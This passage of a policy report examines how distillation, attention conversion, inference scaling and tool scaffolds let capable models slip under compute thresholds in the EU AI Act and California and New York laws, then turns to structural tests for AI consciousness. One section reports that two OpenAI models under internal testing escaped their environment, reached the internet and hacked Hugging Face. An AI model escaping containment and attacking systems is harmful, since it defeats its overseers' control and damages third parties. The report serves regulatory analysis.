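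The conversion did more damage than the multiple-choice scores suggested. Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, retested one of the converted 7-billion-parameter models on harder tasks. On retrieval, which requires finding facts planted in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the original scored 100 percent and the converted model 0.1 percent. On a set of mathematics tests, the average fell from 49.0 to 10.6. The same conversion had lowered the MMLU score by only six points. Goldstein and colleagues had themselves warned of weaknesses on long and complex tasks. When they converted a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, the converted version gained less from extra working than the original did.

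Part of the trouble is that the model has to fit a long text into a small state. Raje and colleagues identify another cause in the training. The usual method trains the converted model only on text from a fixed collection. In use, the model continues its own text, and an early mistake alters the state and affects every later prediction, which the training hasn't prepared it to recover from. The researchers instead have the converted model generate its own answers, use the original model to score every token, and train the converted model on those scores. They also keep a quarter of the attention layers, or 9 of 36 in each of the two reasoning models they converted, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B.

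| Model and conversion | Retrieval, original → converted | Mathematics, original → converted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all attention replaced (Goldstein and colleagues) | 100.0 → 0.1 | 49.0 → 10.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, three quarters replaced (Raje and colleagues) | 99.9 → 100.0 | 81.1 → 67.6 |
| MiMo-7B, three quarters replaced (Raje and colleagues) | 97.0 → 97.7 | 77.3 → 72.2 |

The whole process took about 3 billion tokens, 2 billion of them generated by the converted models. Training on their own text accounts for much of the improvement. With 400 million tokens of training at this stage, a converted Qwen3-4B solved 33.3 percent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, when it trained on its own text, and 17.5 percent when it trained on the original model's answers. This matters for distilling reasoning models in general, because the more effective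 method needs the original model to score every token the student generates, and a developer who has only collected a rival's written answers cannot do that.

The remaining losses are largest on the hardest problems. The converted Qwen3-4B solved 40.4 percent of the 2025 AIME, against 63.7 percent for the original. On MATH-500, an easier set, the scores were closer, at 92.0 and 96.4 percent. The converted models also kept only 87 and 94 percent of their originals' scores on short common-sense questions. Still, distillation makes the change workable. When Raje and colleagues instead limited three quarters of Qwen3-4B's attention layers to the most recent 256 tokens and a few at the start, without distillation, its MATH-500 score dropped to 17.4 percent.

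Larger models can go through the same kind of change. In *Priming*, a study from Amazon, Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026) converted half the attention layers in Qwen3-32B and trained the result further in reasoning. It scored 3.8 percentage points higher than the original on reasoning tests. The original transformer came within 1 percent of the converted model when it received the same further training, so the gain doesn't show that the new architecture is better, but the comparison does show that the conversion itself sacrificed very little performance. The conversion required less than 0.5 percent of the tokens used to train the original, though for the 8-billion-parameter version that could still mean well over 100 billion tokens, far more than Raje and colleagues used.

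Conversion is not yet routine. *Taylor-Calibrate* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls it "still brittle", because a converted model often starts in such poor condition that much of the training goes into repairs. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) says that its conversion method trains on general web text and so may weaken instruction-following and alignment, the behaviour that developers instil after the main training run. It describes this as a common shortcoming of such methods. This matters for a rule about misuse, because a converted model might still be able to write dangerous code but be less likely to refuse.

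### Precision, experts and growth

Some design changes affect what an inspector counts more than what the model does. One is lowering numerical precision. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks a model of 400 billion parameters from 800 gigabytes to 200, though it adds some rounding error. A limit on memory might then no longer apply. Lower precision doesn't change the number of operations in training, but it can distort an estimate of that number based on hardware. Many chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so someone who used the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit training run would estimate about half the true number. California's law counts integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer could not escape it just by switching to integers.

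Another is the mixture-of-experts design, which divides some layers into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, leaving the rest idle. The estimate for Kimi K2 therefore differed about thirtyfold depending on whether the idle parameters were counted. Developers can also enlarge a trained model by adding new parameters and training further. Pistillo and Villalobos collect experiments from 2022 to 2024 in which this saved 20 to 76 percent of the compute needed to train a model of the final size from scratch. In one experiment, training the small starting model took only 1 percent of the total.

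### Moving work outside the model

A developer can also leave the parameters untouched and spend more computation each time someone uses the model, most simply by letting it reason for longer. Each extra token requires another forward pass and can build on earlier tokens. This works best after additional training. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, the scores were 50 and 95 percent. Epoch AI's best guess is that the additional training took less than 10 percent of the compute already spent on GPT-4o, and that the same amount of ordinary training would have made almost no difference. Because o1 had both extra training and more time to reason, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

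Repeated sampling means asking a model for several answers and picking the best. Raje and colleagues report that the converted Qwen3-4B solved 52.5 percent of the 2024 AIME problems on a single attempt and 80.0 percent at least once in eight attempts. The original solved 73.8 percent on one attempt, so extra attempts could make up for what the conversion had lost. If every problem had a 52.5 percent chance of being solved on each independent attempt, eight attempts would have solved 99.7 percent of them. The real figure is lower because the model fails some problems almost every time. The user must also be able to recognise the right answer, which is easier for code that a programmer can test than for an essay or a plan.

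Pistillo and Villalobos give rates at which developers can exchange training compute for inference compute. Their baseline is the inference compute per request of a model whose size and training data are in the most efficient proportion. Raising inference compute to 100 to 1,000 times this baseline usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. Performance then levels off, except in mathematics and coding, where raising inference compute by a factor of 100,000 to a million reduces the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The results behind these rates vary. On one mathematics benchmark, taking ten times as many samples improved performance as much as using five times the training compute. On a coding benchmark, using a thousand times the inference compute improved it as much as using somewhat more than a hundred times the training compute.

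At the general rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 FLOP if each request used a thousand times the usual computation. These rates are best read as rough orders of magnitude, because they rest on data from 2022 to 2024, when reasoning models were new or did not yet exist, and Pistillo and Villalobos say the rates may differ between tasks.

They also point out that the exchange may be bad business, because it makes every request more expensive. Its effect on total computation depends on the number of requests. With 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has about 91 billion parameters and needs 1.8 × 10^14 operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Using a thousand times as much computation per answer raises that to 1.8 × 10^17. Training the larger model would take an extra 9.9 × 10^25 operations, so the smaller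 one would use less computation overall until it had given about 550 million answers. A popular chatbot could pass that number quickly, but someone who wanted a few thousand answers to plan an attack would never reach it. The expense of inference therefore discourages mass-market companies from this form of avoidance much more than it discourages the users whom misuse rules are meant to stop.

Other methods add tools, memory or more copies of the model. A search engine supplies facts the model never learned, and a code interpreter does arithmetic it would get wrong. With external memory, the model can save notes to a file and continue a job too long for it to process at once. Several copies can work as a team, with one dividing up the task and another checking the results. The software that organises all this is called a scaffold. Epoch AI gives Anthropic's Claude Code as an example, and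 attributes the product's added ability to its design and integration, not to further training.

Epoch AI also compared OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with and without tools, and found that it did significantly better with them. Both versions have the same parameters and come from the same training run, so their training compute is the same. Epoch AI calls its estimates of that compute speculative, but an error in them would not affect the comparison. However, a scaffold cannot make up for a weak model, because a model that writes faulty programs will not gain much from being able to run them.

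Scaffolds differ from distillation and conversion in who can use them and when. Distilling or converting a model requires a training process to produce new parameters. A customer can add tools to a finished model long after its developer has reported the training compute, and even after a regulator has tested it. The test result then describes the model only with the tools and number of attempts the tester allowed.

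Developers can combine all these techniques. The converted 32-billion-parameter model from Chattopadhyay and colleagues needs about half the memory of the original, so the same hardware can work on about twice as many answers at once. On problems from the 2025 AIME, it produced correct answers up to 1.6 times faster than the equivalent transformer. Changing the architecture can speed up repeated sampling, which can hide some of the ability lost in the change.

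| Technique | Structural feature changed | Function kept | Function lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Parameter count; training compute of the student's own run | In the MiniLLM data (2023), the same performance as ordinary training with 60% less compute | Varies with the student's size; too strong a teacher can make the student worse | Training the teacher, running it, and training the student |
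| Replacing all attention layers (Goldstein and colleagues) | Attention mechanism; adds a recurrent state | MMLU score of 77.5 against 83.4 at 72 billion parameters | Nearly all long-text retrieval and most mathematics in the 7-billion-parameter model retested | Up to about 700 million tokens; under $2,000 for the largest model |
| Replacing three quarters of them (Raje and colleagues) | As above, with 9 of 36 attention layers left | All retrieval on average; 83% and 93% of mathematics scores | About a third of the score on the 2025 AIME | About 3 billion tokens |
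| Longer reasoning and repeated sampling | Training compute needed for a given level of performance | Roughly that of a model with 100 times the training compute | Speed; little further gain outside mathematics and coding | 100 to 1,000 times the inference compute per request |
| Tools, memory and teams of models | Nothing inside the model | Everything the model could do alone, and often much more | Speed; independence from outside software | Building the scaffold; more inference per task |

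## Compute and capability thresholds in AI law

Whether distillation, fine-tuning or extra tools can take a model outside a law depends on the law's compute threshold and on which computation counts toward it. As of December 2026, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York. A new California bill would lower the state's threshold to 10^25.

### The lines and what counts toward them

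The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including evaluating the model, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against cyberattack. A model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and Article 51 presumes that it has them if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can change this threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and it can designate models as having systemic risk on other grounds. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold or of learning that it will.

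Pistillo and Villalobos quote Recital 111 of the Act, under which "cumulative" computation includes computation used for activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the main training run), fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by another model). If a developer runs one model to write exercises for the next, that computation counts, but computation used to answer users after release does not.

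Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's finished model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The one-third rule determines which company has to comply, but it also allows gradual growth. If each company compares its own work with the model it received, three companies in turn could each add 30 percent of the compute used so far, bringing the total to 2.2 times the original without any of them becoming a provider.

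California's SB 53 likewise counts the compute used in the original training run and in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer carries out later. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results.) Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, sets the same threshold of 10^26 operations and no longer includes a clause on distilled models.

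Illinois has followed the two states with a law that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes as a similar framework inspired by SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. To the extent that Illinois defines frontier models as California does, its law will cover and miss the same models.

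On 7 December 2026, California Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would rework SB 53 and lower its compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. The bill would also place outside evaluators inside AI companies. SB 27, introduced the same day, would limit the share of its compute that a developer may use for AI research and development. Compliance would depend on how the developer classifies its work, so it might try to meet the limit by recording research as product development.

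### Parameters, broad data and the software around a model

Lawmakers have also tried structural markers other than compute, such as parameter count. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required a "dual-use foundation model" to have at least tens of billions of parameters, be trained on broad data, and be applicable in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or be easy to modify so that it did. That last condition is functional, but a model with too few parameters would have fallen outside the definition however dangerous it was.

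Parameter counts have become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter essay, gives the example of a Cohere model, released about a year after the original GPT-4, that outperformed it with roughly one eighteenth as many parameters. Orca, the student model with 13 billion parameters, would at best have been at the edge of the order's definition. Duplicating neurons also changes the count without changing any output. Even so, a draft AI law that a group of Chinese scholars published in 2024 lists parameters, alongside compute and scale of use, as grounds for special treatment.

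SB 53 covers only foundation models, and its definition of them keeps the phrase "broad data". A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A model trained only on genetic sequences is therefore outside the Act at any amount of compute, even if it could help someone design a pathogen. The Biden order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequences, but SB 53 has no equivalent.

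All of these definitions describe a model and leave out the software around it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) defines a model as the trained network and a system as one or more models combined with other software to accomplish a task. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, SB 53 and RAISE impose duties only on those who develop models. A company that builds a powerful agent on somebody else's model has no duties under either law unless it also does enough training to count as a frontier developer.

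SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined "covered model derivatives" to include a copy of a covered model combined with other software, so adding tools would not have taken a model out of the bill's reach. Adding tools to a smaller model would not have brought it under the bill either, because the original model already had to be above the bill's threshold.

### One model under each law

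The second developer in the opening example trained a model from scratch with 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is nearly ten times the AI Act's threshold, so the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. SB 53 and RAISE don't cover the model because it falls 4 percent short of their thresholds, but AB 1 would cover it.

If the developer then fine-tunes the model in three rounds of 2 × 10^24 FLOP each, the total rises to 9.8 × 10^25, then 10^26, then 1.02 × 10^26. SB 53 applies to models above 10^26, so it covers this one only after the third round. The same is true of New York's law if it counts fine-tuning as California does. Splitting the work into small steps does not help the developer avoid these rules. If a customer in Europe did the same fine-tuning, it would add only about 6 percent to the original compute, far below the one-third threshold, so the customer would not become a provider.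 The original developer would still have its own duties.

Distillation is harder to classify. The student model in the earlier example had 100 billion parameters, and its own training run took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below every threshold. Running the teacher took another 10^25 FLOP. Under Recital 111, that computation counts if the teacher was writing synthetic data, which brings the total to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the AI Act covers the student. It is less certain that the computation counts if the teacher only supplied probabilities for existing text, since it then produced no new text. Pistillo and Villalobos think the AI Act does not address model reuse at all. SB 53 does not cover the student whether or not the teacher's computation counts. If the same company trained both models, it is still a frontier developer because training the teacher took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but its duties for frontier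 models don't extend to the student.

Adding tools doesn't change the compute total, so the AI Act still covers the original model and SB 53 still doesn't, whatever the model can now do. If the developer gives tools to the student model instead, and the compute used to run the teacher doesn't count toward the student's total, none of the laws compared covers the result.

| Version of the model | Compute that may count | EU AI Act | California and New York | AB 1, if it counts as SB 53 does |
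|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 9.6 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Fine-tuned by its developer in three rounds | 1.02 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered after the third round | Covered |
| Student distilled from a larger model | 6 × 10^24, or 1.6 × 10^25 with the cost of running the teacher | Covered if running the teacher counts | Not covered | Covered if running the teacher counts |
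| Original model with tools | 9.6 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

### How much fine-tuning should count

When Pistillo and Villalobos wrote in December 2024, Executive Order 14110 was still in force, and it was unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer could have trained a model to just under the threshold, then continued training it and called the extra training fine-tuning. Copying the word "cumulative" from the EU rule would have closed this gap, but they thought that would go too far. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training, and a huge number of people do it. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than a million at the time, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Under a rule that counted everything, training a model to behave safely would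 also count against the developer.

They looked instead for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably makes a model more capable. Their data come from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, in which loss falls with compute roughly as

L ∝ C^−0.15

Repeated measurements of the loss vary by about 1 percent (one standard deviation). To be 95 percent certain of a real improvement, an observer needs a drop of about 2 percent, so that the new loss is 0.98 of the old one. The required increase in compute is then

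C_new / C_old = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4 percent, which they round up to 15. Fine-tuning would count once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, in one round or in total.

The 15 percent figure is less exact than it looks. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, the same calculation gives an increase of about 50 percent. The rule also lets a small difference in added compute determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a model has used 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Another 1.4 × 10^25 is 15.6 percent, so it counts and takes the model over the American threshold of 10^26. But another 1.3 × 10^25 is 14.4 percent, so none of it counts and the model legally stays at 9 × 10^25. In an example from Pistillo and Villalobos, the rule makes models of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP subject to the American threshold. This doesn't follow, because adding 15 percent to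 such a model leaves it far below 10^26.

A more serious problem is that general loss may not reflect the abilities that matter. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite work in which a particular training objective drastically improved performance on practical tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. The 15 percent rule would also have ignored the extra training behind o1, which Epoch AI estimates took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's compute. SB 53 counts such training and is better designed on this point. It can count small amounts without burdening most developers because its threshold of 10^26 operations exempts nearly everyone who fine-tunes a small model.

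### Allowing for other savings

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two fixes for distillation and other kinds of model reuse. A law could cover every student model whose teacher was above the threshold, or it could lower the threshold for reused models by the amount of compute that reuse saves. Their tenfold allowance would put the threshold for these models at 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. Besides the student models discussed earlier, their evidence comes from two reinforcement learning techniques. In kickstarting, a new agent learns from trained ones, and in one experiment it matched an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. Reincarnation, which reuses earlier agents to speed up training, cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match the earlier agent, but only 2 to 5 when the aim was to surpass it. These agents were not language models,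 so the figures support the tenfold allowance only loosely.

The first repair is simpler because nobody has to estimate a saving. But the regulator has to know which teacher model a developer used, and the repair doesn't cover a student model whose teacher was also below the threshold.

For model expansion, in which developers enlarge a trained model, they propose halving the threshold, or cutting it to about a fifth to allow for the largest saving in their data. For inference, they would use their exchange rates to convert extra computation per request into training compute and add it to the total. This is the least practical of their proposals because customers can change the computation per request from one question to the next, so a model could be above the threshold one day and below it the next. They acknowledge that hundreds of models are large enough to reach the threshold this way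 in mathematics and coding.

Casper and colleagues' first accounting principle is to count everything a developer spends on a project, including discarded training runs and the training of teacher models. They compare this with guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which would leave out discarded branches. They cite DeepSeek-V3 as an example of misleading accounts. Its developer reported direct costs of under $6 million, which excluded the training of DeepSeek-R1, the model V3 had learned from.

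The first of two main exemptions covers the compute used to produce open models and data that a developer obtained free from others, since that compute is often impossible to trace and anybody could use the same resources. A company could exploit this by publishing a half-finished model and then building on it without counting the earlier compute, so Casper and colleagues suggest counting anything that the same developer released in roughly the previous six months. The second exemption is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as filtering illegal images out of training data. A developer would have to justify this exemption in an itemised report that an auditor can check.

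Under these principles, how much compute counts toward the student model depends on who owns the teacher. If the developer trained the teacher itself, the full 1.36 × 10^26 FLOP counts and the student is above California's line. If the teacher is an open model from another company, its training compute doesn't count and the student falls below the line. A developer who queries a rival's closed model has to estimate the compute behind those queries, but the principles don't clearly cover the rival's original training run. The accounting therefore works better against a company that hides its own compute use than against one that benefits from another company's.

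Casper and colleagues also recommend separate thresholds for money and compute, with either one sufficient to trigger a law. A developer can lower one total by raising the other. For example, replacing human-written text with model-generated text saves money but takes far more compute. SB 1047 required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million, so a developer could escape it by staying below either threshold. The remaining principles allow reasonable estimates and call for regular updates, perhaps every three or six months. SB 53 provides for an annual review.

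### Frontier models below the line

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some considerably less. They included models that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper with Kaplan, argues that compute reflects progress at the frontier less accurately than outsiders expected, because much of the recent gain came from better algorithms.

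*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. So the models aren't below the threshold merely because Anthropic left out a stage. McCandlish gave no totals for individual models. A commenter on the same page guesses that Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, are above 10^26 and that several versions of Opus are below. If that is right, SB 53 still covers Anthropic's most powerful models but misses others that are nearly as powerful.

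The low totals are evidence of efficient training rather than evasion. McCandlish attributes them to Anthropic's training methods, which he believes are more efficient than its competitors'. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, a change he expects to affect it more than most. The company would have little reason to recommend this if it had designed its models to escape the law.

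A 2024 Hyperdimensional essay predicted that thresholds would encourage developers to use less compute. It compares thresholds with American banking rules, which become stricter as a bank grows. Banks still want to grow despite those rules, whereas developers already want to use less compute because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. This is a good explanation of why thresholds become less effective, but the essay documents no case of a developer deliberately staying under one.

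McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 line had left a real incident outside SB 53's scope. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed this itself, and the state said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

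OpenAI's request for changes to the law points to a different gap. The company wants the Act to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). SB 53 also treats loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. In the Act's findings, as AGORA reproduces them, the legislature calls timely reporting "essential" so that officials learn of emerging risks, but the Act's definition of an incident is much narrower than that aim. An incident has to meet every condition in the Act to be reportable, so both explanations may be right, and lowering the compute line might not have been enough to make the hack reportable.

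California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a review of its AI safety laws, on 18 November. Its recommendations, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include state standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, and power to order an emergency shutdown. Testing during development would address the gap that OpenAI identified. According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 and SB 27 carry out the review's recommendations and in places go beyond them.

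A threshold of 10^25 would cover many of the models McCandlish described, but not permanently. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about two and a half years of progress. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, which would shorten that period. He wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single training run.

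Developers can also engineer around limits on a model's measured performance if the measurement leaves out part of the training. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on common limits, based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but noted that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. A developer could stay within a limit on loss alone and still use reinforcement learning to make its models far better at science and programming. The proposal would rely on the other measurements to detect these gains.

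### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, would use compute only to select models for closer study. Like other defenders, they don't claim that it measures danger. An imperfect correlation with risk is enough for selecting models, just as a doctor may use a cheap screening test to decide which patients need a more expensive one.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after Newsom's veto of SB 1047, argues that without a filter such as a compute threshold, a government looking for dangerous capabilities would have to require costly evaluations of every new model. Large companies could pay for these, but many startups could not, and thousands of the tests would be run on models that obviously posed no such risk. Other filters, such as a model's number of users or its demonstrated impact, correlate less well with performance,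 and regulators can often measure them only after release. The article makes this case only for what it calls anticipated risks, such as help with building a biological weapon, and accepts that compute is a poor guide to problems like racial bias or fake sexual images.

The argument about cost is strong, because testing everything would be wasteful and even a regulator who cared only about capability would need some way to choose which models to test first. The prediction about where dangerous abilities will appear is weaker. Transformer observed in 2024 that frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. It suggested setting a threshold between GPT-4's compute and the compute then expected for GPT-5, and raising it later if tests found nothing dangerous. But OpenAI went on to train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic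 has since advanced the frontier with models below 10^26. A regulator who raised the threshold on the assumption that each generation would use more compute could have missed the models that most needed testing.

An evaluation can clear a harmless model that the filter flagged, but models the filter misses are never evaluated. This is a reason to set the filter's threshold low and accept more false alarms, as doctors do when missing a disease would be fatal.

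Transformer anticipated that reasoning models such as o1 might weaken the link between training compute and capability, and suggested counting reinforcement learning or even inference toward the compute total. It also mentioned a clause in earlier versions of SB 1047 that would have covered models with capabilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold. It called such clauses "a bit of a fudge" but sometimes necessary. SB 53 and the AI Act already count reinforcement learning done before release, and frontier Claude models were below California's threshold even with it included, so counting it was not enough to cover them.

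Lowering the threshold would burden small developers less than the defence implies. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations with models above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 with models above 10^24. A threshold of 10^24, a hundred times lower than California's, would therefore have spared almost every startup at that time. Both counts will have grown since, because chips have become cheaper and faster. Training a 10^25 model would have cost about $10 million at the prices they used, which a well-funded young company can afford. A revenue condition like the one in SB 53 can exempt such companies from the heaviest duties, but it also exempts a small company that builds a dangerous model.

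## Criteria for consciousness and welfare

Regulators can test whether a model below a compute threshold is dangerous, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system has experiences, such as pain, that would make its welfare matter for its own sake. Scientists judge other people's experiences mainly by what those people report, and a language model trained on human writing can produce similar reports whether or not it feels anything. Some researchers therefore propose examining how a system is organised inside. Developers could redesign systems to avoid rules based on these proposals, as they can with compute thresholds. But on some theories, consciousness depends on the structure itself, so a developer who removes it also removes any experiences the rule exists to protect.

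### Loops, broadcasts and Φ

Recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed, ties consciousness to feedback. When light reaches the eye, signals first sweep forward through the brain's visual areas. According to the theory, this sweep is unconscious, and experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) describes some of the evidence. When subjects consciously saw a figure against a background, feedback raised activity in an early visual area after about 100 milliseconds. The rise did not occur under anaesthesia or when a second image masked the figure.

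The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, in which the mind consists of many specialised systems working in parallel. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to the other systems, so that someone who sees a dog can name it and step out of its way. Textbooks place the workspace in densely interconnected regions of the brain, but the theory may not need those connections. Doerig and colleagues sketch a version without feedback, in which each layer of the workspace copies its contents to the next and other processes can read from any layer. Albantakis points out that the theory doesn't define broadcasting precisely, which makes it hard to say whether an unfamiliar system has a workspace.

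Integrated information theory starts from experience instead of the brain. Its proponents identify features that they think every experience has, such as forming a unified whole, and infer what a physical system must be like to have them. The quantity Φ measures how much the system does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, explain why Φ depends on feedback. To calculate Φ, one divides the system in two, cuts the influence that runs across the division in one direction, and works out how much this changes how the system moves from state to state. Φ comes from the cut that makes the least difference. A feedforward network can always be divided so that the second part has no influence on the first. Cutting in that direction changes nothing, so Φ is zero.

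Nobody can calculate Φ for a large system, because the number of subsystems to check doubles with every added unit. A network of ten units has about a thousand subsystems, and one of 300 has about 2 × 10^90. Worked examples typically have three to six units, according to Albantakis. Brain researchers use approximations instead. One of these is low in people in a coma and high in people who are awake, but different approximations can give very different results. A regulator who accepted the theory would need a simpler test, such as whether a system contains feedback.

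Other views give structure less importance. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* contrasts integrated information theory with biological naturalism, which holds that consciousness needs a living substrate, and with computational functionalism, which holds that the right computations are enough regardless of what carries them out.

### The indicator list

In 2023 a team of 19 researchers, led by the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long, turned several of these theories into a checklist. *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* (Simon and Long, 2023) describes the method as finding fairly clear indicators associated with leading theories, then assessing whether AI systems satisfy them.

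The checklist has 14 indicators. Two come from recurrent processing theory, including the use of recurrence in the modules that handle the system's input. Four come from global workspace theory, including specialised modules, a workspace with limited capacity, and broadcast from the workspace to every module. The others draw on further theories and include monitoring the reliability of the system's own perceptions and learning from feedback to pursue goals. A system with more indicators is a stronger candidate for consciousness, but the list sets no threshold for counting as conscious.

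The team adopted computational functionalism as a working assumption, so it left out integrated information theory. Albantakis notes that recurrent processing theory fits that assumption only if recurrence is a feature of the algorithm. On that reading, a program that repeatedly applies the same operation to its own results is recurrent, even if different hardware performs each repetition. The team judged that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel recounts in *AI and Consciousness* that it also found "no obvious technological barriers" to conscious AI on a wide range of mainstream theories. A revised version of the list appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2025.

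By the end of 2025, no law protected AI systems on the basis of such a test. The few statutes that addressed their status, such as Idaho's in 2022 and Utah's in 2024, denied them legal personhood. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient. Denying personhood does not rule out welfare protection, which many animals have without being legal persons. But no redesign could make an AI system a legal person under laws like Idaho's, because they exclude it for being AI, whatever its structure or abilities.

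### The unfolding argument

If a future law protected AI systems with feedback, a developer might replace such a system with a feedforward one that behaved identically. Doerig and colleagues used the possibility of such replacements to argue against the theories behind such a law. They call recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory "causal structure theories" because both make consciousness depend on how a system's parts interact. Their argument has four premises.

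The first is that scientists rely on physical measurements, which in consciousness research depend on subjects' reports. In a masking experiment, for example, a subject presses one button if they saw the figure and another if they didn't.

The second premise is that for any system with feedback there is a feedforward system that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and vice versa. Doerig and colleagues cite theorems showing that networks of either kind can approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes. As a practical example, they note that a feedforward network played Atari video games at a superhuman level in 2013, and a recurrent network replicated this in 2015.

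According to the third premise, no experiment can distinguish two systems with the same inputs and outputs unless it measures what happens inside them. The fourth premise rules out relying on such measurements, because researchers cannot assume from the start that some internal activity indicates consciousness when the relation between the two is what they are trying to discover.

Together, the premises imply that these theories are either false or unscientific. They are false if the feedforward copy could be conscious, and unscientific if their defenders insist that it is unconscious, because no experiment can support or undermine that claim.

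Doerig and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with an imaginary operation. Surgeons replace the part of a person's brain that processes sound, which has many feedback connections, with a feedforward implant that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The person still says they enjoy the sound of rain. Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with chips doesn't settle whether they still hear it, because his chips would preserve the feedback that the implant removes.

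### Unfolding a network of three neurons

A very small network illustrates what the second premise requires. After each bit it receives, the network outputs 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. For the bits 1, 0, 1, the correct outputs are 1, 1, 0.

With feedback, three neurons are enough. Let s be the current output, which starts at 0, and let x be the next bit. Two neurons compute

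a = max(0, s + x)

b = max(0, s + x − 1)

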